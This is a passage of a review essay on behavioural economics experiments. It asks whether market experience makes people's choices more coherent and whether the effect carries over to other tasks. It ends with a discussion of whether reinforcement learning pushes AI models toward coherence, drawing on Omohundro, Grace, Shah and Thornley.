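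In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (2002; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2005), Haigh and List compared 54 people from the exchange's trading floor with 64 University of Maryland students. The floor group included brokers, clerks and exchange employees as well as people trading for themselves, but Haigh and List found no significant differences between these types and called them all traders.

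Everyone received 100 units of money in each of nine rounds and decided how much of it to bet. A bet had a one in three chance of winning two and a half times the stake, and otherwise lost the stake. Some people placed a bet and saw the result in every round. Others chose one stake for three rounds at a time and then saw only the combined result.

The bet is favourable on average, but a loss-averse person may still refuse it. For each unit at stake, a single round is worth

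⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × λ

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds, the combined result per unit is +7.5 with a probability of 1/27, +4 with a probability of 6/27, +0.5 with a probability of 12/27, and −3 with a probability of 8/27. Someone who judges only the total values it at

(1 × 7.5 + 6 × 4 + 12 × 0.5 − 8 × 3λ) / 27

which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. A person with a λ of 1.4 would therefore refuse each bet separately but accept three together. The odds are the same, but the chance of seeing a loss falls from 67% to 30%.

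Haigh and List expected professionals to be much less susceptible than students. The table shows how much each group bet on average.

| Average bet, out of 100 units | Results every round | Results every three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45.6 | 74.3 |
| Students | 50.9 | 62.5 |

Seeing results less often raised the traders' bets by 29 units and the students' by 12. The pattern was similar in three further rounds, in which people bet the money they had earned. Traders staked 39% of it when they saw every result and 60% when they did not, while students staked 41% and 49%.

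There is good evidence that the traders were inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they were more inconsistent than the students. When people saw every result, the difference between traders' and students' bets was small enough to be due to chance. Traders bet significantly more than students only when results came every three rounds, and the simple test behind that finding treats repeated bets by the same person as independent. Haigh and List report that a regression allowing for repeated bets supported the same conclusion. The traders' behaviour can also be seen more favourably, because betting everything maximises average earnings, and the traders who saw results every three rounds came closer to doing that than any other group.

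More feedback helps people only if they can learn something about their decisions from it. Here everyone already knew the odds, so a lost bet didn't show whether betting had been wise. The traders who saw every result had more feedback but responded by betting less, which reduced their expected profit from about 12 units a round to about 8.

It is unclear why professionals should be more sensitive to this than students. Perhaps a trading floor, where profits and losses change by the minute, teaches people to judge their positions over very short periods. People who already think this way may also be more likely to become traders, which is the same selection problem as in the sportscard experiments. Haigh and List suggest instead that people may think about risky choices differently from riskless ones, such as swapping memorabilia. They proposed this after seeing an unexpected result, and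 the experiment did not test it.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

The disposition effect is an anomaly because an investor's purchase price has no bearing on what a share will do next. Apart from considerations such as tax, it should not affect whether she sells a winner or a loser. Researchers usually measure the effect as

share of gains realised − share of losses realised

where an investor realises a gain or loss by selling. Suppose someone has ten shares that have risen and ten that have fallen, and sells three of the risers and one of the fallers. She has realised 30% of her gains and 10% of her losses, so her disposition effect is 20 percentage points.

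A literature review in *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* (2023) cites evidence that the disposition effect is smaller among more sophisticated investors and among more experienced ones. It also lists studies that found the effect among professional investors, including mutual fund managers. The review gives two reasons to expect less of it among professionals: traders learn on the job (treatment), and those who keep making costly mistakes may not survive (selection).

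*Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 237 financial professionals, of whom 34% showed the disposition effect. The researchers measured each person's attitudes to risk and uncertainty separately from their beliefs about how the asset would perform. The effect seemed to come mainly from these beliefs, which the professionals did not change enough when they received new information about their asset's performance.

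A simplified example shows how this single error can produce both halves of the disposition effect. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset rises 70% of the time and a bad one rises 30% of the time. After three rises in a row, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, puts the chance that the asset is good at

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

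After three falls, the chance is about 7%. An investor who raises her estimate only to 60% after the rises and lowers it only to 40% after the falls will be too ready to sell the winner and too willing to keep the loser, even if she is not loss-averse.

If people held on to losing shares because realising a loss was painful, feedback might not help, since losing more money might not change how they felt. Mistaken beliefs are easier to correct in principle, because events can contradict them. But prices are so noisy that an investor may need a very large number of trades to notice that she has been updating her beliefs too little. The 34% figure also does not measure how much these professionals had already learned, because we would need to know how they behaved before they entered finance.

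Other researchers argue that what looks like a disposition effect can be sensible. If a price tends to return to its earlier level (mean reversion), a trader should sell after a rise and hold after a fall. Commodity prices often behave this way, while share prices on average do not. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* tested this with 193 professional traders, most of whom dealt in commodities. Each trader saw ten price charts, each marked with their supposed entry price, and decided whether to keep or close the position. Before any intervention, the traders showed the disposition effect for mean-reverting securities and the opposite pattern for the rest. Both patterns are consistent with maximising profit.

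The reply is sound in principle, but this experiment gives it limited support. The researchers classified a security as mean-reverting if its price changed direction in the five weeks after the decision, which was information the traders did not have. The result therefore means that traders tended to close winning positions when the price was about to turn. They may have recognised signs of the turn in the charts. But with only six securities in one group and four in the other, a few charts that happened to look like turning points could have produced the same pattern, however many traders saw them.

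Halfway through, the researchers told the traders about the disposition effect and advised them to hold winners and cut losses. The advice changed decisions about both kinds of security, improving returns when prices kept moving in the same direction and reducing them when prices reversed. The traders followed it even where the disposition effect had been making them money. A researcher who measured only the disposition effect could have mistaken this for an improvement in both cases.

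But knowing about the anomaly may not be enough to avoid it. Rotaru, Kalev and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring cognitive talent across domains to reduce the disposition effect in investment*, had 68 young adults play an investment game with instructions to avoid the effect. Few had traded before. They still realised gains more often than losses, by 12 percentage points on average, although the best strategy was to realise losses far more often. Their only feedback was the final value of their portfolio, from which they could learn how well they had done but not which decisions had been mistakes.

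### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Golfers, traders and investors differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show that feedback matters. Comparing two decisions that the same people make for a living is more informative. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examines 783 professionally managed share portfolios from 2000 to 2016, mostly run for institutions such as pension funds. The average portfolio was worth $573 million. The data include 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales, so the managers had plenty of practice at both.

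Buying and selling require much the same judgment, namely how well a share will do compared with the alternatives. To measure skill at each, the researchers compared what a manager did with what would have happened if the manager had picked a share from the portfolio at random:

value of a purchase = return on the share bought − average return on the shares held

value of a sale = average return on the shares held − return on the share sold

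Over the following year, the managers' purchases beat random buying by almost 1.2 percentage points, while their sales did 0.8 points worse than random selling. The estimated loss from selling ranged from about 0.5 to 1 point, depending on how the researchers adjusted for risk and chose the comparison shares, but it was always statistically significant.

The way managers chose which shares to sell looks incoherent. Selling badly would not by itself show this, since a person with consistent preferences can still make poor forecasts. But managers were more than 50% more likely to sell a share if its recent return was among the best or worst 5% in their portfolio than if it had performed close to its benchmark. When several managers held the same share on the same day, those in whose portfolios its return stood out were more likely to sell it. The share's prospects were the same for all of them,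 so the other shares in the portfolio seem to have affected the decision. Managers showed no such preference for extreme returns when they bought.

The managers got rid of their biggest losers as readily as their biggest winners, so this is not the disposition effect. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers save time by considering only the shares that stand out, then sell those they feel least committed to. In the weeks when a manager's sales were most concentrated on extreme performers, those sales lost 2.2 points over the following year. In the weeks when they were least concentrated, the loss was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. The same manager could evidently sell better at some times than at others, so a fixed lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

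Interviews with the managers suggest that they pay little attention to selling. Several described it as a way to raise cash for the next purchase. One said, "When I sell, I'm done with it," and reported deleting the company's name from the firm's list of shares to research.

To test whether attention matters, the researchers looked at days when companies announced their earnings. These dates are known in advance, and they give managers a reason to think carefully about a share they already hold. Sales of a company's shares on its announcement day did 1.5 points better over the following year than other sales, enough to make them better than random. Purchases did not improve detectably, as we would expect if managers were already thinking carefully about what to buy.

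This evidence is only suggestive. The improvement in sales is borderline significant after a year, though it is clearer after nine months. The estimate for purchases is so imprecise that purchases could have improved just as much. Announcements bring new information as well as attention, so managers may sell better on those days simply because they know more.

The feedback managers receive may explain why they have not noticed the problem themselves. A bad purchase stays in the portfolio, where the manager and the client can see it losing money, but a bad sale is discovered only if someone keeps following a share the fund no longer owns and compares it with the shares the manager kept. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues cite Hogarth's point that learning requires frequent and consistent feedback, and argue that standard reports to clients reveal poor purchases much better than poor sales.

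If this is right, a person's choices can be coherent in one part of a job and not in another. The same fund manager, working with the same shares and incentives, can choose carefully when buying and be swayed by irrelevant comparisons when selling. Practice does not explain the difference, because these managers sold almost as often as they bought. This also suggests that feedback, rather than practice alone, may explain the sportscard dealers' success. A dealer who refuses a good swap still has the card and may later see what the other one sells for, whereas a fund manager can avoid finding out what a sale cost.

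The feedback explanation is still a hypothesis. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues proposed it to explain a gap they had already found, and their data on trades and holdings do not show what feedback each manager received. Clients' interest in new investment ideas could also explain why managers concentrate on buying, whatever feedback they receive. A direct test would give randomly chosen managers regular reports on how the shares they sold performed against the ones they kept. If missing feedback is the cause, those managers' sales should improve while other managers' sales stay worse than random selling.

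## Whether people's consistency carries over to unpractised goods and tasks

Fund managers who choose shares carefully when buying seem to choose carelessly when selling, so consistency does not always carry over even between two parts of the same job. Other researchers have tested for transfer, the effect of practising one task on behaviour in an unpractised one. Their tests range from swapping an unfamiliar good at a familiar market to playing abstract games in a laboratory. If feedback teaches people to be coherent in general, the benefit should carry over at least to tasks similar to the one they practised.

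### Mugs and chocolate at a card show

The smallest change from what people have practised is to trade new goods in a familiar way. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, tested this case by repeating Knetsch's swap experiment with mugs and chocolate bars at a sportscard market.

| Experience with sportscards | Share who swapped |
|---|---|
| Collectors making fewer than 6 trades a month | 8% of 74 |
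| Collectors making 6 or more trades a month | 31% of 55 |
| The busiest of these, making 12 or more | 56% of 16 |
| Dealers | 48% of 62 |

Dealers and the busiest collectors behaved much as standard theory predicts. List concluded that people learn to overcome the endowment effect even in situations they have not met before. According to List, most of the learning concerns selling, since experienced people were more willing to part with what they had. That fits the idea that practice reduces trade uncertainty.

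The benefit of trading experience does seem to weaken when people move from cards to mugs. In List's earlier experiment with sports memorabilia, 47% of the visitors who made six or more trades a month swapped, compared with 31% in the mug experiment. Without the 16 busiest collectors, the mug figure drops to about 21%. Engelmann and Hollard find it surprising that people need so much practice before they freely swap such ordinary things. But the samples are small, and a difference as large as that between 47% and 31% would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result for the busiest collectors is even less certain, because 9 swaps out of 16 are compatible with any true rate from 30% to 80%. The dealers provide better evidence, because the range for their true rate is narrower, at about 36% to 61%.

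Selection is a bigger problem here than it was with cards. List did not decide who traded a lot, and someone who has never been attached to possessions will part with a mug as easily as with a card. Such a lifelong trait should show up with every kind of good, while a learned skill may work only where the person learned it. A difference between dealers and other people that extends to mugs is therefore at least as much evidence for selection as for transfer. Engelmann and Hollard avoided this problem in their forced-trading sessions by deciding who had to trade, but the contrast between their two groups was weak.

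The setting was also familiar. Everyone in List's experiment had come to a place where people trade all day, so they might behave differently elsewhere.

### Penalties in one setting, none in the other

Preference reversals allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can penalise them in one setting and see whether they also decline in another. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, ran two such settings in parallel. People who reversed their preferences lost money in the first setting, much as they would to a money pump, but not in the second. The losses in the first setting reduced reversals in the second as well, and people became more consistent mainly by lowering the prices they stated.

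It is hard to know what people carried over, though selection is not a problem here because the experimenters imposed the losses. Take Anna again, who prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. She might learn that her prices should agree with her choices, and cut her price for the long shot to $3. Or she might learn only that high prices for long shots lead to losses, and make the same cut. Lowering both prices would not be enough, because halving them gives $2 and $3, which is still a reversal. But a rule of pricing long shots lower would remove the reversal without any thought of consistency.

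The fall in prices fits either explanation. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had found that people who reverse their preferences have usually overpriced the long shot, so people who had worked out what the bets were worth to them would also lower their prices.

People who prefer the long shot to the safe bet could help to separate the two explanations. They will price the long shot higher if they have learned to be consistent, but lower if they have learned to bid low on long shots, which would be the opposite of the usual reversal. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found that opposite reversals became common after long exposure to markets, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

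Testing a different anomaly would distinguish real consistency from a learned bidding rule even better. Suppose a man asks $7 for a mug and would pay $3 for one. If penalties on gambles have taught him to name lower prices, he might now ask $5 and offer $1, leaving the gap as wide as before. If they have taught him consistency, the two prices should move towards each other. *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007) followed up the first experiment by moving from parallel settings to crossovers between different kinds of decision.

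How long the effect lasts also matters. A person who faces two settings at the same time may answer both the same way because that is easiest, without having learned anything she would still apply a month later.

### Peanuts and arbitrary numbers

Traders might also become resistant to a bias that never directly hurt them in trading, such as anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's later estimates towards it. Anchoring seriously challenges the idea that people are coherent, because if the value a person puts on a book depends on a number she has just written down, she does not seem to have a stable value for it.

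Alevy, Landry and List (2008), in *Anchors Away*, tested for anchoring at sportscard shows in Virginia. They gave each person either an unopened packet of American football cards or a large jar of peanuts. Each person wrote down the last three digits of their social security number as a price (123 became $1.23), said whether they would sell the good for that amount, and then named the lowest price they would accept. A coin toss decided which answer would count. If it was the lowest acceptable price, the researchers compared that price with a randomly drawn one.

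The numbers had little effect overall. People with digits above the median asked for $4.41 on average, and those with digits below it asked for $4.17, a difference that could easily be chance. Dealers showed no sign of anchoring for either good. Ordinary consumers showed none for the cards but a hint of it for the peanuts. Alevy and colleagues take the dealers' resistance with peanuts as "limited evidence" that stable preferences carry over to other goods in similar trades.

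The evidence that ordinary consumers were anchored was weak. The effect had a p-value of 0.09 after the researchers excluded people who gave contradictory answers, and it was not significant in a regression that controlled for age, income and other differences. If consumers were barely anchored, there was little anchoring for the dealers' experience to remove.

Pricing a jar of peanuts may not have been very different from the dealers' usual work, either. Alevy and colleagues remark that dealers expect people to offer them almost anything. One of the three researchers had once turned down an offer to trade a pair of tights, supposedly worn by Marilyn Monroe, for a baseball card.

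The clearest anchoring was among 14 people who had been in the card market for a year or less. Those with high digits asked for $6.00 on average and those with low digits for $4.49. In the regression, an extra dollar in the arbitrary number raised newcomers' asking prices by about 54 cents. This would fit the idea that a little market experience protects people from anchoring, but 14 people is a very small sample. Leaving out one person, who had refused $9.19 and then asked for 50 cents, changes the p-value from 0.083 to 0.015.

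The contradictory answers measure incoherence more directly than the anchoring does. About 19% of people gave them. Roughly three quarters of this group had agreed to sell at the first price and then named a higher one as the lowest they would take, which looks like haggling. People who contradicted themselves had spent less time in the card market than those whose answers agreed, though the difference was again only borderline significant. As with the mugs, selection could explain it.

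### Children choosing snacks

Each of these experiments tested for a single anomaly. A more general test checks whether any stable set of preferences could explain a person's choices. Its only assumption about what the person likes is that they prefer more of a good to less.

Suppose that a girl can choose between several combinations of crisps and juice. On one sheet she picks

A: 2 bags of crisps and 5 boxes of juice

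although she could have had

B: 5 bags of crisps and 2 boxes of juice.

On another sheet she picks B over 3 bags of crisps and 5 boxes of juice, which is A plus an extra bag of crisps. Her first choice implies that she likes A at least as much as B, and her second implies that she likes B at least as much as something better than A. No stable preferences could produce both choices. Economists call this a violation of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The axiom also rules out contradictions that appear only across a chain of several choices.

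List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, gave this test to 277 young people aged 6 to 18, with an average age of about ten and a half, at a shopping mall that was hosting a sportscard show. Each chose a combination of crisps and juice from each of 11 sheets and received their choice from one of the sheets. Fifty-eight had come for the card show and were already part of the card market. The other 219 were at the mall for other reasons. As in List's later experiment near Chicago, the researchers gave 110 of these a package of cards and memorabilia worth about $25 and gave the other 109 nothing, switching between the two treatments every hour. Seven months later they repeated the test with chewing gum and chocolate bars.

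This is a demanding test of transfer. Choosing between snacks involves no haggling, selling or prices, so a child could not pass it by using tricks learned at a dealer's table.

At the start, the young card traders averaged 1.7 violations and the children who received the gift averaged 4.5. About 29% of the traders and 69% of the gift group had at least one violation. By the second test, the children who received the gift and used it to trade had 1.9 fewer violations than before, while those who received no gift and stayed out of the market hardly changed. The estimated benefit of about two fewer violations is large compared with the effect of growing a year older, which was only about half a violation.

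That comparison leaves out the children who did not do what their group was meant to do. Eight children without the gift began trading anyway, and their violations fell by about four, while two children with the gift never traded, and theirs rose by five. These children chose whether to trade, so excluding them reintroduces selection bias. When every child is counted in the group List and Millimet assigned them to, violations fell by about 1.6 in the gift group and about 1.0 in the other, a difference of only 0.6. The difference shrinks partly because a quarter of the group without the gift also traded. Adjusting for that implies about 0.9 fewer violations for each child who traded because of the gift. List and Millimet's own estimates that correct for children's choices about trading are too imprecise to rule out no effect.

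Dropouts add to the uncertainty. Only 104 of the 277 children came back for the second test, including 38% of those with the gift and 28% of the non-traders without it. Since that test took place at another card show, the children who returned may have been those who had taken to the hobby.

List and Millimet also found that children who traded more improved more. Among the children given the gift, 19 became regular participants in the card market, and their violations fell by 3.6. Another 21 traded only what they had received, and their violations fell by 0.4. If trading is what helps, a brief spell of it evidently does very little. But the researchers assigned only the gift, and the children chose whether to keep trading. Those who were becoming more organised or better at arithmetic that year might have committed fewer violations as a result and also found trading more rewarding.

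In their review *Field Experiments in Markets*, Al-Ubaydli and List (2016) report that 38% of the children with trading experience still violated the axiom. A child can also pass the test without much thought about what they want, by taking the option with the most crisps on every sheet. Trading may have taught some children to follow a simple rule like that, which would make them consistent in the test without making them better at getting what they like.

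List and Millimet then put some of the same children, aged 12 to 14, into a small market as buyers. The good was a baseball card made worthless elsewhere by a moustache drawn on it, and the researchers privately told each buyer how much a card was worth to them in that round. Prices settled at about the level that supply and demand predicted, even when every buyer had made many inconsistent choices about snacks. Alevy and colleagues got a similar result with adults who were new to the card market. The average first trade was at $17.70 or $9.50, depending on which misleading earlier price the researchers had announced to everyone, but the two sets of prices had largely converged by the third round. Orderly prices are therefore poor evidence that traders have become coherent, because the rules of exchange can produce such prices without any change in the traders.

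### Professionals in unfamiliar roles

Some skills fail to transfer even within the same market. The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest bidder to overpay in an auction for something that is worth the same to everyone but whose value nobody knows exactly. Suppose a box of cards would resell for $100 and the bidders' guesses run from $80 to $120. If everyone bids close to their own guess, the person who guessed $120 wins and loses money. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Glenn Harrison and List in which professionals from sportscard shows avoided the curse in their usual role but not in unfamiliar ones. Someone who understood why it happens should have avoided it in any role, so the professionals seem to have learned how to behave in one role, perhaps without learning the reason.

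Laboratory results for financial traders are more mixed. Al-Ubaydli and List report that professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade still showed the Allais paradox, though less than students did. People who show this anomaly prefer a sure prize to a gamble with a higher average payout, but switch to the gamble when the experimenter cuts the chances of winning both by the same proportion. In another experiment, participants used a private clue and other people's guesses to judge which of two situations they were in. The professionals followed the rules of probability less often than students did, but they did so equally often for gains and losses, while the students' behaviour differed between the two. Measuring only accuracy or only consistency would therefore have given a misleading picture of how experience had affected the professionals.

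### Soccer players in the laboratory

The best-known dispute about transfer concerns randomising, a skill in competitive games that coherence does not require. It is relevant here because the players have had years of quick feedback on it, and the laboratory version keeps the structure of the problem but removes everything else familiar to them.

A player taking a penalty kick wants to be unpredictable. Suppose he wins 60% of the time if he and the goalkeeper both choose left, and 70% if they both choose right. If they choose differently, he wins 95% of the time when he goes left and 90% when he goes right. If he goes left with probability *p*, the goalkeeper gains nothing by favouring either side when

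0.60*p* + 0.90(1 − *p*) = 0.95*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 4/11, or about 36%. The kicker then wins 79% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. This is called minimax play. Getting the percentage right is only part of it, since each choice must also be independent of the ones before, or the goalkeeper could learn the pattern. People asked to behave randomly usually alternate too much.

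Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional soccer players play a game with this structure for money in a laboratory, along with a more abstract card game. The professionals came close to minimax play in both, and their choices showed no obvious pattern from one round to the next. Students without their experience did much worse. The professionals' skill seemed to have carried over from soccer to very different tasks.

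In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Steven Levitt, List and David Reiley (2010) did not find that skill carried over when they tried the same kinds of games with American professional soccer players, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students. None of the groups generally played close to minimax, and the professionals had no clear advantage over the students. Levitt and his co-authors think the most likely reason is that professionals cannot transfer their skill at randomising to an unfamiliar setting. Differences between Spanish and American soccer players might explain part of the conflict with the earlier study, but not why the poker players, who must be hard to predict to bluff well, also failed.

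John Wooders (2010) reanalysed Palacios-Huerta and Volij's data in *Does Experience Teach?* and found that the soccer players had not played randomly. Those who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. A kicker who goes left 46% of the time in the first half and 26% in the second averages 36%, which is the minimax rate, but a goalkeeper who noticed the change could hold his success rate to about 76% in either half instead of 79%. This self-correction also brings the final total closer to the ideal than random play normally would. Wooders found that the spread of totals across the professionals did not match what random play produces, and that the students came closer to minimax play in each of these respects.

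The soccer players may well have carried over part of their skill, such as a sense of roughly how often to choose each side. But his reanalysis removes the best evidence that they carried over all of it, and the results for poker and bridge players don't support that claim.

### A year of support at school

The strongest evidence that people can become more coherent in general comes from a study of education rather than markets. In *The role of education interventions in improving economic rationality*, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi, Booyuel Kim and Cristian Pop-Eleches (2018) studied a randomised programme in Malawi that gave female secondary school students financial support for one year. The support reduced absence and dropout and raised scores on a qualifying exam. Four years after the programme, the researchers measured the consistency of the students' choices with scores based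 on the same theory of revealed preference as List and Millimet's test. Students who had been offered the support were more consistent, and differences in the cognitive and other skills the researchers measured did not explain this.

Students received the support at random, so selection cannot explain the result, though it might explain the card dealers' behaviour. The four-year gap also makes it unlikely that the students were repeating a recent trick or trying to please the experimenters. The cause of the improvement is less clear. More schooling may have made the students better at reading instructions and working through unfamiliar problems on paper, which would help in any test of this kind. The money itself or the students' later lives could also have contributed.

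The mechanism probably was not feedback on inconsistent choices, because nobody at school penalised these students for making them. People may need general habits of attention and reasoning for their consistency to carry over widely, and trading may supply those only to some extent.

| Practised task | Test task | Result | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading sportscards | Swapping mugs and chocolate | Dealers swapped about half the time, the least active collectors 8% | People chose their own level of experience |
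| Pricing gambles, with losses for reversals | Pricing gambles in a parallel setting without losses | Fewer reversals, mainly through lower prices | People may have learned a pricing rule |
| Dealing in sportscards | Pricing peanuts after seeing an arbitrary number | No sign of anchoring among dealers | Other consumers were barely anchored, and dealers are used to odd offers |
| Trading cards after receiving a gift | Choosing between snacks | About two fewer violations among children who traded | The benefit is much smaller and uncertain when every child stays in the assigned group |
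| Bidding in a usual auction role | Bidding in an unfamiliar role | Professionals fell for the winner's curse again | They may have needed only a little practice in the new role |
| Professional soccer, poker or bridge | Abstract games that reward randomising | One study found near-ideal play, and another did not | The reanalysis found patterns in the successful players' choices |
| Secondary school, with a year of financial support | Choices testing revealed preference, four years later | More consistent choices | The cause may be schooling, money or later experience |

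## How reward training resembles market discipline and where it differs

Practice often makes people more consistent at the tasks they have practised, but the evidence that this carries over to other tasks is mixed. Some writers on AI expect more of machines. They think a sufficiently advanced AI will be coherent in everything it does, because incoherence is costly and training or competition will get rid of costly behaviour. Applied to reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more or less likely according to the reward they earn, the argument is:

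1. Incoherent choices earn less reward than coherent ones.
2. Training removes behaviour that earns less reward.
3. Therefore, an AI with enough training becomes coherent.

Both premises hold for some kinds of incoherence and fail for others.

### Where the argument comes from

In an early version of the argument, *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) expects advanced AI of any design to strive for roughly rational economic behaviour unless its developers prevent this. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Other people can also offer them bets that they will accept and are certain to lose. Competitors therefore push each other towards rationality, both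 in markets and in evolution.

Omohundro adds that this pressure affects only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects more from an AI that can improve itself, because it could examine its own structure and remove weaknesses nobody has found yet, as long as doing so does not take too many resources. His case for general coherence therefore depends on self-improvement, which ordinary reward training does not require.

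Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways that losses from incoherence could lead to more coherent AIs. An AI might reform its own preferences, as Omohundro expects. The process that produces the AI might favour coherence, as reinforcement learning would. Or coherent AIs might outcompete incoherent ones, as in a market. Grace discusses self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar, but says she has not thought them through.

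Neither Omohundro's talk nor Grace's essay discusses the experiments on market experience, and nobody seems to have explicitly applied those experiments to AI. Comparing experienced traders with trained models is therefore an inference from separate lines of research. The closest work is *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023), which used reinforcement learning to train artificial traders in a simulated market. Traders that had never experienced a price bubble learned to follow recent price movements, which made bubbles bigger. Traders that had experienced bubbles learned to trade on the asset's underlying value, which tended to suppress bubbles. The study did not test whether experience made the traders more consistent.

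Researchers also use reinforcement learning to model human traders. In *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets* (2015), simulated traders use their own past results to decide where to trade and whether to buy or sell. Their learning rule is a special case of one that fits people's behaviour in repeated games reasonably well. This makes the comparison with AI more plausible, but even if a rule predicts how people adapt within one game, they may not become coherent outside it.

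### Whether incoherence always costs something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that any behaviour counts as coherent if we are free to choose the preferences that explain it. Take whatever an AI would do after each possible history *h*, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the AI would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever an AI does, it perfectly maximises some utility function U. An AI that drives in circles between three cities, for example, may prefer to visit them in that order forever. We therefore can't predict anything about an AI's behaviour from its coherence unless we also know what kind of thing it prefers.

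Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because developers decide what counts as success. If they reward a delivery robot for parcels delivered per litre of fuel, the robot loses reward by driving in circles, even if we can describe it as wanting to. This is compatible with Shah's argument, which is only that intelligence does not by itself imply having goals. He treats the chance that people will deliberately build AI with goals as a separate question. But his example shows that the first premise depends on what the grader measures, because two choices can conflict without affecting the score.

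Grace replies that an AI's outward behaviour is not all that matters. She describes an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for access no better than the original membership gave. If the assistant's choices come from preferences for better memberships and for money, which it weighs differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an observer could suppose it wanted exactly this sequence. Grace adds that coherence could matter without ruling out any behaviour, by making some behaviour more likely.

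In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes a claim common in writing on AI safety. Writers often cite theorems as proof that an agent risks needless losses unless it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Thornley finds that none of these theorems proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not address losses.

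One of these axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

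Despite the gap, she can avoid a money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Without this rule, she might give up the egg and a dollar for the album, then give up the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley shows that the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her definite preferences are consistent, she knows which trades are coming and she can plan ahead. An AI that followed the rule could keep its preferential gaps without losing anything, so training would have no loss to remove.

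A numerical reward can still close some of these gaps. If a grader gives the egg seven points and the album six, a model that sometimes takes the album loses a point each time it does. Thornley's objection is therefore stronger for options that the reward never compares. An agent with gaps can also have stable preferences, so the objection is more about whether consistency would make an AI maximise expected utility than about whether AI will be consistent.

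*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* responds to confusion about these arguments with a small result for agents that value only the state they end up in, which excludes Shah's preferences over whole histories. This assumption is reasonable for training that scores only the final result, such as whether a piece of software works, but it does not cover training that also rewards how the model got there.

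The strength of the pressure towards coherence is also unclear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that an AI faces some pressure if it starts out at least slightly goal-directed, but that advanced AI need not be coherent. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a similar criticism of Omohundro, that an agent may be exploitable without anything driving it to become rational. Grace accepts that the strength of the pressure is unknown, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

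### How training corrects a mistake

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a task and assigns a probability to each action it could take.
2. It picks an action at random according to these probabilities.
3. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores the result.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions with good scores more likely and actions with poor scores less likely.

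The model learns only from what it tries. Engelmann and Hollard give the same explanation for why timid traders learn so little in a free market.

As an illustration, suppose that a model holds a mug and can swap it for a chocolate bar, which its grader scores higher. The model swaps with probability π, and a single parameter θ controls this probability through the formula π = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Under a basic learning rule, each swap changes θ by (1 − π) times the reward for swapping, and each refusal changes it by −π times the reward for keeping the mug. Since swaps happen with probability π and refusals with probability 1 − π, the expected update is

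π(1 − π) × (reward for swapping − reward for keeping).

This is 0.25 times the difference in reward at a swap rate of 50%, but 0.063 times at 6.8%, the rate among List's inexperienced sportscard visitors. The swap rate rises about 16 times more slowly at 6.8% than at 50%, because a change in θ also has less effect on π when π is close to zero.

If swapping earns one point more than keeping, and the algorithm multiplies each update by 0.1, the model needs about 190 average updates to go from a swap rate of 6.8% to 50%. Starting from 1%, it needs about 1,080, and from 0.1%, about 10,100. A model that never swaps does not learn at all. (List's 6.8% was an average over people, many of whom may never have considered swapping, so the formula does not describe how quickly they would have learned.)

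Training is therefore slow to correct a model that rarely tries the better action, unless developers force it to explore. List's lottery tickets and the forced trading in Martinique did something similar for people. Developers can make a model's choices more random, reward it for trying unusual actions or make some of its choices for it. If they forced it to swap in half its attempts, it would get feedback on 50 swaps in every 100 attempts instead of about 7. How much it learned from them would depend on how the algorithm treats actions the model did not choose.

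Language models may not start out with people's reluctance to sell, since every model tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave a lower price for selling a good than for buying one.

### Practice and survival

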